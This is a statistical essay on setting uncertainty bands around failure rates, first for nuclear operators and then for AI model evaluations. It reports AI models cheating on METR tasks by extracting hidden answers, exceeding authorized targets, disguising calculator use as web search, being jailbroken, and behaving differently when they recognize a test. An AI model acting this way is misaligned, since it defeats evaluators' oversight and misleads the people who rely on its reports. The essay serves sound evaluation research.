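Each artificial run has its own error probability, drawn independently from the same distribution. Before that value is known, the chance of failure on the run is the mean of the distribution. A thousand runs with a mean of 0.055 will therefore produce about 55 failures whether the error factor is 2 or 10, and the failures will follow the same statistical pattern. Because the failures can be used to estimate the mean but not how much the crews differ, the fall in the model's error factor from 6.4 to 3.6 must depend on the priors or the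 details of the calculation.

The priors have a large effect on the error factor. With 11 failures in 200 runs, the broad priors give an error factor of 6.4. When Greco and colleagues instead assume beforehand that the error factor is probably between 1.5 and 5, and that the HEP is about right, the same runs give 3.4. They justify the upper limit by citing common practice in HRA and the handbook. That is reasonable when data are scarce, but the result can't then count as independent support for the handbook's error factors.

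Repeated runs by each crew would help show how much crews differ. Suppose 100 crews each perform a task ten times, with an average failure rate of 0.1. If all the crews are equally good, only about one of them should fail four times or more. If half have an error probability of 0.02 and the other half 0.18, about four should, even though the total number of failures is about 100 in both cases. Similarly, having several crews attempt each of many tasks would show how much the tasks differ.

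Real crews may also be consistently good or bad across tasks, but the model assumes that a crew's skill on one task is independent of its skill on another. If weak crews are weak at everything, a PRA that combines several actions by the same crew will underestimate the chance that all the actions fail, even if the band for each action is right.

More data will not solve the problem for rare errors. Greco and colleagues estimate that their model would need more than 10,000 runs for HEPs below 0.001. The draft handbook gives these HEPs its widest bands, with an error factor of 10, so those bands are the hardest to check in a simulator.

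### Whether the table, the analyst or the category is wrong

Suppose an analyst predicts an HEP of 0.003 with an error factor of 3, and a large number of runs shows a rate of 0.03. The table entry may be wrong, in which case the handbook needs a new number. The entry may be right for its own task, but the analyst may have chosen the wrong one, in which case the analyst needs clearer instructions. Or the analyst may have chosen the best available entry, but its category covers tasks whose error rates differ tenfold. The category then needs a wider band or a finer division.

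Kirwan's results do not separate these causes, but they give some evidence about them. Analysts using HEART often disagreed about which general type of task applied, and those using THERP or JHEDI broke the same task into different steps. The earlier comparison at Ispra also pointed to differences between analysts. Boring and colleagues report that teams using THERP looked up different tables, or different rows of the same table, even after the organizers had defined the error precisely.

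Kirwan's 72% doesn't require the table entries to be badly wrong. If each estimate includes an error from a table with an error factor of 3, that error accounts for only about 10% of the total variance on the logarithmic scale. The analyst's choices, the differences within categories and the errors in the recorded rates would have to account for the rest. An error factor of 3 could therefore be right for a table entry even though the final HEP needs one of about 30.

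A test that separated the causes would have several analysts assess the same tasks, with several tasks from each category and enough runs to measure each error rate. The US study did part of this. More than one team used each method, so researchers could distinguish a weakness in the method from a mistake by one team, but the study had too few crews to measure low error rates.

The NRC has been collecting better data for its newer methods. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra sort results from plant operation, simulators, experiments and expert judgment into 27 tables. They acknowledge that many older methods lacked a strong basis in data, and that the resulting uncertainty has sometimes been large enough to affect regulatory decisions. Better tables should reduce errors from wrong entries, but analysts can still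 disagree about which row to use.

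## What repeated trials say about an AI failure rate

An AI system is much easier to test repeatedly than a control-room crew. A tester can run the same model on the same task a thousand times, reset it after each run, and count the failures. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used simulations in this way to compare how often OpenAI's models carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks.

The usual statistical interval around the measured failure rate covers only sampling uncertainty, which comes from running a finite number of trials. It assumes that the prompts, the scoring and the harness (the software around the model) stay the same. Messing (2026) warns in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that standard intervals therefore cover the true value less often than they should, and that the problem gets worse with more data.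 The pooled bands for simulator crews had the same fault.

### From failure counts to error factors

When failures are rare, their number approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number of failures. An exact 90% interval excludes the failure rates that would make the observed count too unlikely. If a system fails once in *n* trials, the interval runs from 0.051/*n*, the rate at which one or more failures would occur 5% of the time, to 4.74/*n*, the rate at which one failure or none would occur 5% of the time.

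The error factor is again the square root of the ratio of the upper end to the lower. For one failure, it is √(4.74/0.051), or about 9.6. The table gives the error factors for other failure counts.

| Failures in 1,000 trials | Exact 90% interval for the rate | Error factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 to 0.0047 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 0.0004 to 0.0063 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 0.0008 to 0.0078 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.0054 to 0.017 | 1.8 |
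| 30 | 0.022 to 0.041 | 1.4 |

An error factor of 10 in the handbook is therefore about as informative as one observed failure, and an error factor of 3 is about as informative as three. For example, three failures in 1,000 trials give almost the same uncertainty band as the handbook entry "0.003, EF 3".

These error factors are larger than the earlier ones for plant records because they come from exact intervals, which have to be wider to guarantee at least 90% coverage whatever the true rate is. The earlier ones came from the Jeffreys prior, which is meant to give 90% coverage on average. With the Jeffreys prior, an error factor of 3 corresponds to about two failures instead of three.

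The first few failures narrow the band quickly, but later ones narrow it much less. For larger numbers of failures *k*, the error factor is roughly exp(1.645/√*k*), so reducing it to 1.2 takes about 80 failures. If the true rate is 0.003, that requires about 27,000 trials.

An error factor also doesn't show how lopsided the interval is when there are few failures. With one failure in 1,000 trials, the interval runs from about a twentieth of the observed rate to less than five times it. A tester who puts an error factor of 9.6 around the observed 0.001 gets an upper end of 0.0096, twice as high as it should be. The lognormal that matches the interval has a median of about 0.0005. With ten or more failures, the difference is too small to matter.

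You can't calculate an uncertainty band from a percentage alone. A failure rate of 0.1% could mean one failure in 1,000 trials, with an error factor of 9.6, or 100 failures in 100,000 trials, with an error factor of 1.2. Readers of a system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model, therefore need the number of failures as well as the rate.

### When nothing fails

If a system has failure probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/*n*. After a thousand trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 0.003, and a bound of one in a million requires about 3 million such trials.

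When no failures occur, the lower end of the exact interval is zero, so the ratio of the two ends is undefined and no symmetric error factor describes the result. Using a prior distribution can produce an error factor, but its value then depends mostly on the prior. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the Jeffreys prior gives a 90% interval from 0.000002 to 0.0019, an error factor of 31. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives 0.00005 to 0.003, an error factor of 7.6. The lower ends differ by a factor of about 26, even though the evidence is the same. It is better to report the upper bound alone, or to name the prior if a risk model needs a full distribution.

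A record with no failures can also be weaker evidence of safety than a record with one failure. No failures in 100 trials gives an upper bound of 0.03 on the failure rate, while one failure in 10,000 trials gives an upper bound of 0.0005, about 60 times lower.

### The dispute about small samples

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended a simpler interval. If the observed rate over *n* trials is *r*, its standard error is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), and the 95% interval is *r* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages over many independent trials are approximately normal. Developers at the time mostly published benchmark scores without intervals. The technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models was an exception, but Miller thought that some of its intervals were too narrow and others too wide.

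The formula works well for a score of 65% on 5,000 questions. But Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that specialized tests often have only tens or hundreds of questions because experts have to write them. They simulated tests with known true rates and found that with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When a system fails every question or none, the formula gives an interval of zero width.

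The formula does far worse than 92.5% when failures are rare. Bowyer and colleagues drew their true rates evenly from 0 to 1, so few were near 0. If the true rate is 0.001 and a tester runs 1,000 trials, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures. The interval then shrinks to the single value zero and misses the true rate, so a nominal 90% interval has at most 63% coverage.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval (a corrected formula from 1927) or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. They consider the exact interval too wide. Their simulations give the Bayesian interval some advantage because they drew the true rates from the uniform distribution used as its prior, which guarantees the right coverage on average. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian interval still generally did at least as well as Miller's formula.

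Both recommended 90% intervals can miss the true rate when failures are rare. If the true rate is 0.0002, 1,000 trials have an 18% chance of producing at least one failure, and when they do, both intervals start above the true rate. Their coverage is therefore 82%, compared with 98% for the exact interval. This error makes the system look less reliable than it is, which is usually the safer direction. For rare failures, the Bayesian and exact intervals have almost the same upper limit, so a tester who mainly wants to know how high the failure rate could be can use either.

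### Why 1,000 runs may be worth 149

All these intervals assume independent trials, and repeated runs of one task are not independent. Suppose a tester has 50 tasks and runs each one 20 times. Some tasks are much more likely than others to trigger the failure, so the result of one run helps to predict the next run of the same task. If the correlation between two runs of the same task is *ρ* and each task has *m* runs, the variance of the overall rate is larger than for independent trials by a factor of

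1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

Survey statisticians call this the design effect. With *m* = 20 and *ρ* = 0.3 it is 6.7, so the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 149 independent ones. Running the same tasks more times would add little, because even an unlimited number of runs would be equivalent to only 167 independent ones. Running 1,000 different tasks once each would give 1,000 independent runs.

Thirty failures in 1,000 independent trials give an error factor of 1.4. With a design effect of 6.7, the same 30 failures count as about 4.5, and the error factor rises to about 2.4.

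Miller gives a similar example, in which question difficulty is spread evenly. Running each question twice cuts the variance by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of reruns can cut it by more than two thirds. The remedy is to average the runs of each question first and calculate the interval from those averages. *scBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents analyze gene activity in single cells, does this with 394 tasks run three times each. The interval is less reliable when failures are rare, because nearly all the task averages are zero and one or two unusual tasks determine its width.

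Different questions can also be related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error three times as large, so the questions give about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, the standard error rose by 10%.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much such groupings matter. One test consisted of school mathematics problems made from templates by changing details such as the numbers. The correlation within a template was 0.74, so a model that solved one version usually solved the others. The standard deviation of the score was 9.2 percentage points when the 100 problems came from ten templates and 2.7 when they came from 100 templates. The usual 95% intervals covered the true score only 51% of the time.

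For programming tasks from the same software repository, the correlation was typically only 0.03 to 0.04. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. A tester therefore can't use the same correlation for every test.

Estimating the correlation from the test itself is also risky when the test has few groups. When Qiu used a standard method that resamples whole groups, the 95% intervals had 85% coverage with ten templates and 53% with two repositories. Widening the usual intervals with a correlation estimated from earlier or separate results raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. Qiu tested ordinary success rates, and the correlation would be harder to estimate for rare failures.

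With no failures at all, the data contain no information about the correlation. If failures are scattered evenly over tasks, 1,000 clean runs on 50 tasks give an upper bound of 0.003. If a few tasks always trigger the failure and the rest never do, the 20 runs of each task count as only one, and the bound is 0.058. For example, if 4% of all such tasks always triggered the failure, a random set of 50 would still contain none of them 13% of the time.

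The number of independent runs that the 1,000 runs are equivalent to also depends on what the tester wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the tester only wants the failure rate on the 50 tasks, it doesn't matter that another set might have been harder, and the runs are equivalent to about 1,430 independent ones. If the tester wants the failure rate on similar tasks in general, they are equivalent to 149. Safety claims are nearly always about the wider population, because users will bring tasks that are not among the tester's 50.

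NIST also recommends considering regression models that estimate the difficulty of each question. These can give narrower intervals but require more assumptions. *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a talk that favors such models, accepts that Miller's paper is statistically correct but calls it "very myopic".

### Planning the number of runs

Public guidance covers how to plan a test more fully than how to interpret a count of failures. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to weigh statistical power against cost when choosing the number of questions and trials. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the UK and the US. The document does not cover how to interpret results or how to test a model's likelihood of behaving in a certain way, and many of the failures that worry safety researchers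 fall into that second category.

AISI has released a tool called optstop that continues a test where the uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimate is precise or stable enough. This can save a lot of computing, but "stable" needs a careful definition when failures are rare. A hundred runs without a failure look stable, but they would happen 37% of the time with a failure rate of 0.01 and 90% of the time with a rate of 0.001. A tester looking for rare failures should decide before starting what upper bound on the failure rate is needed, then keep testing until there are enough runs to support it.

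### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Even a large test is small compared with the use of a popular model, which may answer billions of queries a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to close part of this gap by getting more information from each query. An ordinary test records only whether the model failed, but a model that has never failed on a query can still have a 0.001 probability of failing on it. The researchers estimated this probability for each query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer from the model's own word probabilities.

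Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest failure probabilities, so Jones and colleagues extrapolated from those. They gave each query with failure probability *p* a score of −ln(−ln *p*). A result from extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the top score by about the same amount. This means that −ln *p* for the top query shrinks by about the same factor each time.

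For example, suppose a test of 1,000 queries finds that the top 1% have a failure probability *p* of at least 0.001 and the top 0.1% at least 0.01. Between these two points, −ln *p* falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Another fall of a third gives 3.1 for the worst of 10,000 queries, and one more gives 2.0 for the worst of 100,000, which is a failure probability of about 0.13. The forecast is sensitive to its starting values: if the top 0.1% had a probability of 0.005 instead of 0.01, it would drop from 0.13 to 0.04. Jones and colleagues fitted their line to the ten highest scores, which reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

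The main experiment used generated queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. It used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the actual value 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share was 86%.

The 72% matches the result for Kirwan's analysts, but the error factor of about 33 that it implied for them would be too optimistic for these forecasts. Lognormal errors of that size would average about 0.7 orders of magnitude, but the forecasts missed by an average of 1.7. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of 10 must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses probably involve extremely small probabilities, since the average error in the probabilities themselves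 was below 0.02.

Other forecasts were more accurate. Forecasts of the share of queries on which the model would fail with more than a chosen probability were typically off by a factor of 6 or 7. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment were typically off by a factor of about 20 when based on a test of 1,000 queries. In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers, forecasts of the highest failure probability were typically off by a factor of only 1.5.

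Jones and colleagues' method did better than a lognormal distribution fitted to all the queries. The lognormal underestimated the highest failure probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method, and its forecasts of the share of bad queries were typically off by a factor of 2,000 or more. This shows how badly a curve fitted to ordinary cases can predict extreme ones, such as those in the upper tail of a lognormal HEP. It is not direct evidence against lognormal HEPs, because they fitted the lognormal to −ln *p* instead of to *p* itself.

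The forecasts have no uncertainty bands, which Jones and colleagues leave to future work. A tester could build a rough band from the errors they measured, but only for similar behaviors and similar amounts of extrapolation, since they simulated deployments at most a thousand times the size of the test. The method also assumes that real users send the same kinds of queries as the tester, but people who want a model to misbehave will change their queries when the first ones fail.

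## What changes in test conditions say about an AI failure rate

An AI's failure rate can change when users rewrite their queries or when someone switches to a new harness, grader or model version. Running more trials under the same conditions doesn't reduce this uncertainty. To estimate it, the tester has to change a condition and measure the failure rate again. The ratio of the two rates can be compared with an error factor. If a second grader finds three times as many failures in the same answers, an error factor of 1.4 that covers only sampling uncertainty is far too small to include the difference between graders.

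### Prompts and harnesses

The evidence on how prompt wording affects failure rates is mostly qualitative. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, believes that the harness prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, but it gives no rates for different wordings. *The Great Pretender* (2026) cites Fraser and colleagues, who found surprisingly large differences in safety results from chance and trivial changes in procedure. Testers who want a ratio of failure rates for their own system can write several versions of the prompt and divide the runs among them.

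More numbers are available for harnesses, but most measure a model's ability to finish a task. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports some of the largest differences, from tests of software repair. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) describes a harness whose score depended on how thoroughly the testers had connected it to the benchmark. *ShellBench* (2026) compares eleven models in five harnesses, and two of the models did much worse in the Claude Code harness than they did on average. The table converts these results to failure rates.

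| What changed | Failure rates | Ratio | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, two harnesses | 32% and 66% | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 Medium, the same two harnesses | 54% and 88% | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| One harness, full or minimal connection to the benchmark | 27% and 81% | 3.0 | 12 |
| Muse Wonder Full, average of five harnesses or Claude Code | 53% and 62% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, average of five harnesses or Claude Code | 39% and 47% | 1.2 | 1.4 |

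A failure rate of 54% can't double, so the ratio of the odds is a better guide than the ratio of the rates to what a similar change might do to a rare failure. If a new harness multiplied the odds of a 0.1% failure by 6.2, the rate would rise to about 0.6%. This estimate is rough because the reasons a model fails to finish a task may be quite different from the reasons it does something dangerous.

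The first three rows are also extreme cases. In *ShellBench*, the standard deviation of scores around each model's own average was between 1.4 and 4.7 percentage points, depending on the harness. Some of that variation is chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* points out that earlier comparisons had not checked whether changing the harness moves a score more than rerunning the same one. *MedicalHarness* (2026) separates the two effects for medical tasks, attributing 58% of the variance to differences between models, 12% to harnesses, 12% to particular combinations of model and harness, and 18% to reruns. On planning tasks, where success is rare, reruns account for 40%.

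Averages can hide large changes in individual cases. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested a Qwen model on 570 cases in two harnesses. The outcome differed between harnesses on 134 cases. The model succeeded only in one harness on 75 of these and only in the other on 59, so its overall success rates differed by less than 3 percentage points.

The kind of failure can change too. On one set of cases, a GLM model had nearly the same overall failure rate with two harnesses, but it acted too early in 66% of runs with one and 29% with the other, while its failures to act at all rose from 1% to 37%. So even when the overall rate barely changes, the rate of the one kind of failure a safety tester cares about may have more than doubled.

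### Two harnesses for the same puzzles

The foundation ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

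Both scores compare the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, so subtracting either score from 100% doesn't give a failure rate. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

If we treat the shortfall from 100% as a rough stand-in for a failure rate, the best scores from the two harnesses give shortfalls of 37.3 and 0.1 points, a ratio of 373. Each score is the best from six levels of reasoning effort, and the best level differed between the harnesses. At the same level of effort, the ratio is between 20 and 41 for five levels and about 450 for the sixth, where the adapter's shortfall is 0.1 points. The ratios of 373 and 450 should not determine the width of a band, because they depend on the last decimal place of a score.

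Astra's score also varied with reasoning effort, from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapter. A tester who varied effort only in the adapter would have concluded that effort hardly affects the score.

OpenAI had tested similar settings on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using the public games. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old messages raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%. The score nearly tripled, but the shortfall from 100% fell by a factor of only 1.4, so a ratio measured on one model is a poor guide to the ratio for the next.

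### Repeated attempts and automated graders

A failure rate per attempt can be much lower than the rate for someone who keeps trying. Suppose a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, works on 1% of attempts. If every harmful request has the same 1% chance, 63% of requests will succeed at least once in 100 attempts. If 1% of requests always succeed and the others never do, the share stays at 1%. *The Great Pretender* adapts a method that uses a beta distribution to model how the success rate varies between requests. A beta distribution with a mean of 1% and a first parameter of 0.1 gives 22% after 100 attempts. Since the single-attempt rate is 1% in all three cases, a tester also has to know how successes are spread across requests to predict the result of repeated attempts.

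The measured failure rate also depends on the judge that decides which answers count as failures, usually another AI model. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges on the same 596 answers, of which people had labeled about 45% harmful. Gao's figures imply that a classifier trained for the task flagged 53% of the answers, while three general chat models flagged 36%, 8% and 3%. The highest rate is about 17 times the lowest. The chat models were small and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a developer's grader may do much better. The trained classifier's rate was within a factor of 1.2 of the human rate.

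A grader's false flags inflate the reported failure rate more when failures are rare. If a system fails in 0.1% of its answers and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the reported rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the grader's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. But precision falls as failures become rarer, so a value measured on a set where nearly half the answers are harmful can't correct the rate from a test where one in a thousand is harmful.

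In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people check 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The paper reports both that 1,437 of them were harmful and that 78% were, but 1,437 is only 22% of 6,642. The count implies that the judge flagged 4.6 times as many answers as were harmful, and the percentage implies 1.3 times as many. The count is more plausible, because the most common human rating was the least harmful one. Neither figure counts harmful answers that the judge missed, because nobody checked the answers it had passed.

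Four other judges did little better than guessing on a balanced sample of these answers. One judge had already rated every answer in the sample harmful, so the sample was harder to classify than ordinary traffic.

False alarms accumulate when an attacker makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, an attacker who gets 1,000 harmless answers has a 63% chance of at least one apparent success. Schwinn and colleagues studied an attack that tries up to 10,000 versions of each request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks but the lowest after correction.

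The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a jailbreak that succeeded against Claude Haiku 24% of the time under a rule-based judge and 64% under a ChatGPT judge. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 40% and 36%.

### Three time horizons for one model

Even a perfect grader needs a rule for doubtful cases. METR gives models more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then calculates each model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

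In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
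| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the first interval is about 3.5 times the estimate, but changing the scoring rule can raise the estimate by a factor of 24. METR does not consider any of the three values robust. Partly based on other benchmarks, it believes the model's abilities are not far beyond those of its rivals.

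A time horizon is a task length, so horizons that differ by a factor of 24 do not imply failure rates that differ by the same factor. If the odds of success are inversely proportional to task length, a task of 11.3 hours would have a failure rate of 50% under the strictest rule and about 4% under the most generous one, a ratio of about 12. With a different relationship between length and success, the ratio could be much larger or smaller.

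How to score runs in which the model cheats depends on the question. Someone who wants the work done as requested should count cheating as failure, as METR normally does. Someone worried about cheating itself should report the share of runs in which it happens. Discarding those runs left METR without data for several informative long tasks.

### Choice of tasks and model versions

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a failure rate can depend on the choice of tasks. One of OpenAI's standard tests consists of user prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content on 16.9% of the test's prompts for violence, compared with 13.7 per 100,000 answers in ordinary use, a ratio of about 1,200. Across the seven categories in which the test found any failures, the ratio ranges from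 about 60 to 1,200, although differences between graders may explain part of the gap.

Such a test still helps find weaknesses, but its failure rate gives almost no information about how often ordinary users will see a failure.

Changes between model versions were usually much smaller. Williams and colleagues followed nine kinds of disallowed content through three successive updates, and the median change across the 27 comparisons was a factor of 1.5. The largest was a factor of 18, for extremist content, but that rate rose from only about 0.1 to 2 per 100,000 answers. Rates also drifted from week to week while the same model was in use, and for a typical behavior this drift was larger than the change between versions. OpenAI was updating the model's system prompt and other settings during this time, so the drift does not come only from users.

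Occasionally an update changes a failure rate by a large amount. In a test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. Sol ran without its production safeguards. A band around Sol's 48% that allowed only for sampling uncertainty would have been useless for predicting Astra's rate.

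### From the test to actual use

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a developer can forecast a model's failure rates before release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer from each, and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader counted cases of 20 kinds of misbehavior in the new answers. After release, the same grader counted them in real conversations with the new model.

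The table compares three ways of forecasting GPT-5.4's rates, using the rates in their results. A miss is the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller.

| Forecast | Behaviors | Median miss | Within a factor of 3 | Worst miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed conversations | 20 | 1.5 | 17 | 21 |
| Same rate as the previous model | 20 | 1.5 | 16 | 5 |
| Difficult test prompts | 9 | 1.9 | 7 | over 30 |

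An error factor of 3 would have covered 85% of the replay forecasts, but all nine misses larger than a factor of 1.5 were underestimates. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. A lognormal distribution with the same median miss has an error factor of about 2.6 and would give an error that large a probability of less than one in a million.

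Overall, forecasting that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate as replay. Replay was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But the previous model's rate was certain to be off by at least that factor for these behaviors, and a forecaster doesn't know in advance which behaviors will change.

For the difficult prompts, Williams and colleagues used results from earlier models to convert failure rates on the test into failure rates in use. The resulting estimates were least accurate for extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, the two categories in which GPT-5.4 had no failures on the test.

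Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through the same model to see why replay went wrong. The users and the model were the same, so any difference from the actual rate had to come from the test setup. The setup caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst miss would have been a factor of about 2.5. Differences between old and new conversations mattered less, at least over the few months in the study. But when public conversations from 2023 and 2024 replaced recent ones, the average miss rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

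These results are probably better than a forecaster should generally expect. The team revised its forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the outcomes. The same grader measured the forecast and the outcome, so the two could have matched perfectly even if the grader missed half of all failures. The data exclude business customers, developers who use the model through its API, and conversations with attached files. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

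Agents are harder to test by replay because their actions change files and other systems. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of an agent's tools. When that model had access to the original code and past responses, a third model picked the imitation as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. The researchers used this method to forecast misbehavior rates for GPT-5.5 agents, but did not compare the forecasts with rates in later use.

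Replay also can't include attacks that nobody had invented when the conversations took place. The difficult prompts are a better guide to how often attackers succeed, but they come from attacks on earlier models. A band based on the misses in the table therefore shouldn't cover deliberate misuse.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave better, or just differently, when it recognizes that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own transcripts into tests and real use. It labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from traditional tests, 5.4% of those from real use, and 5.1% of the replayed transcripts.

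Recognizing a test when asked is different from thinking about being tested during the task. In two groups of alignment tests, which look for deception and similar behavior, the model's written reasoning mentioned being in such a test in 1.2% and 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% in real use. Reasoning about oversight more generally appeared in 62% and 76% of the test runs and 0.12% of real conversations.

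None of these figures measures how much the failure rate changes, but they allow a rough calculation. It assumes that the model never misbehaves in runs where it mentions the test, and that it would have misbehaved in those runs as often as in the others if it had not recognized the test. If it mentions the test in 26.8% of runs, the true failure rate is about 1.4 times the measured one. If the same assumptions hold for all runs where it reasons about oversight (76%), the true rate is about 4 times as high as measured. If the model recognizes every test without saying so, the ratio has no upper limit.

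The test could also overestimate the failure rate, since a model that treats the task as an artificial puzzle may take shortcuts that it would avoid with a real user. A tester can't tell from the recognition rate alone whether to raise or lower the estimate.

### The case for fixed conditions

ARC Prize keeps its Standard harness so that people can compare models from different companies under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. In that comparison, the shortfall from 100% appears to fall by a factor of about 900, but it falls by a factor of 2.5 when both models use the Standard harness.

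A band over every possible condition can also be too wide to use. Across both harnesses and all levels of effort, Astra's shortfall ranges from 0.1 to 82.5 points. A company that will run the model in one harness at one level of effort needs the result for that configuration. The wider range is more useful to a regulator who has to consider thousands of companies with different configurations.

When two things are compared under the same fixed conditions, as in the earlier comparison of two control panels, an error they share cancels out. But a harness can affect some models more than others, and that difference does not cancel. In *MedicalHarness*, the combinations of model and harness account for as much variance as the harnesses themselves. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models on a benchmark. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested models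 on three benchmarks and found that the best harness for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models differed between them, while a Kimi model did best in the same harness on all three.

A common harness therefore makes a comparison repeatable, but it may still favor one model. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings used in its own products. This is sensible for predicting how those products will behave, but it also gives each developer some control over its own score. ARC Prize now plans to publish results from both harnesses, clearly labeled. This costs more, but readers can check whether a difference between two models appears with both harnesses before they rely on it.

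## Ways to set an uncertainty band on an AI failure rate

A company that will run a model in one known harness can largely rely on tests in that harness. Anyone estimating the failure rate in another harness, or with real users, has to add a margin for differences the test did not cover. The margin can come from a table of fixed factors, a statistical model of how settings differ, a cautious upper bound or the judgment of experts. The tester can also decline to give a number.

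### A worked example

Suppose a tester runs a model 10,000 times in one harness and counts 30 failures. The rate is 0.003, with a sampling error factor of 1.4. The company plans to use the model in a different harness and with real users. For illustration, assume an error factor of 3 for the change of test setting and 5 for the step to deployment. If the three sources of uncertainty are independent and lognormal, the variances of their logarithms add up:

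ln EF = √((ln 1.4)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 5)²) = √(0.11 + 1.21 + 2.59) = 1.98.

The total error factor is about 7.2. The 90% band runs from about 0.0004 to 0.022, and the mean is about 0.006, twice the measured rate.

Sampling contributes 3% of the variance, the change of setting 31%, and the step to deployment 66%. Another million trials in the same harness would lower the total error factor only from 7.2 to 7.0. If better evidence about deployment cut the error factor for that step from 5 to 3, the total would fall to 4.9.

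So far, we have assumed that deployment is as likely to lower the failure rate as to raise it. OpenAI's replay forecasts suggest that this may be too optimistic. Williams and colleagues give forecasts and outcomes for nine kinds of disallowed content over three model releases. Of these 27 forecasts, 18 were too low, eight were too high and one matched the outcome. The actual rate was typically 1.4 times the forecast.

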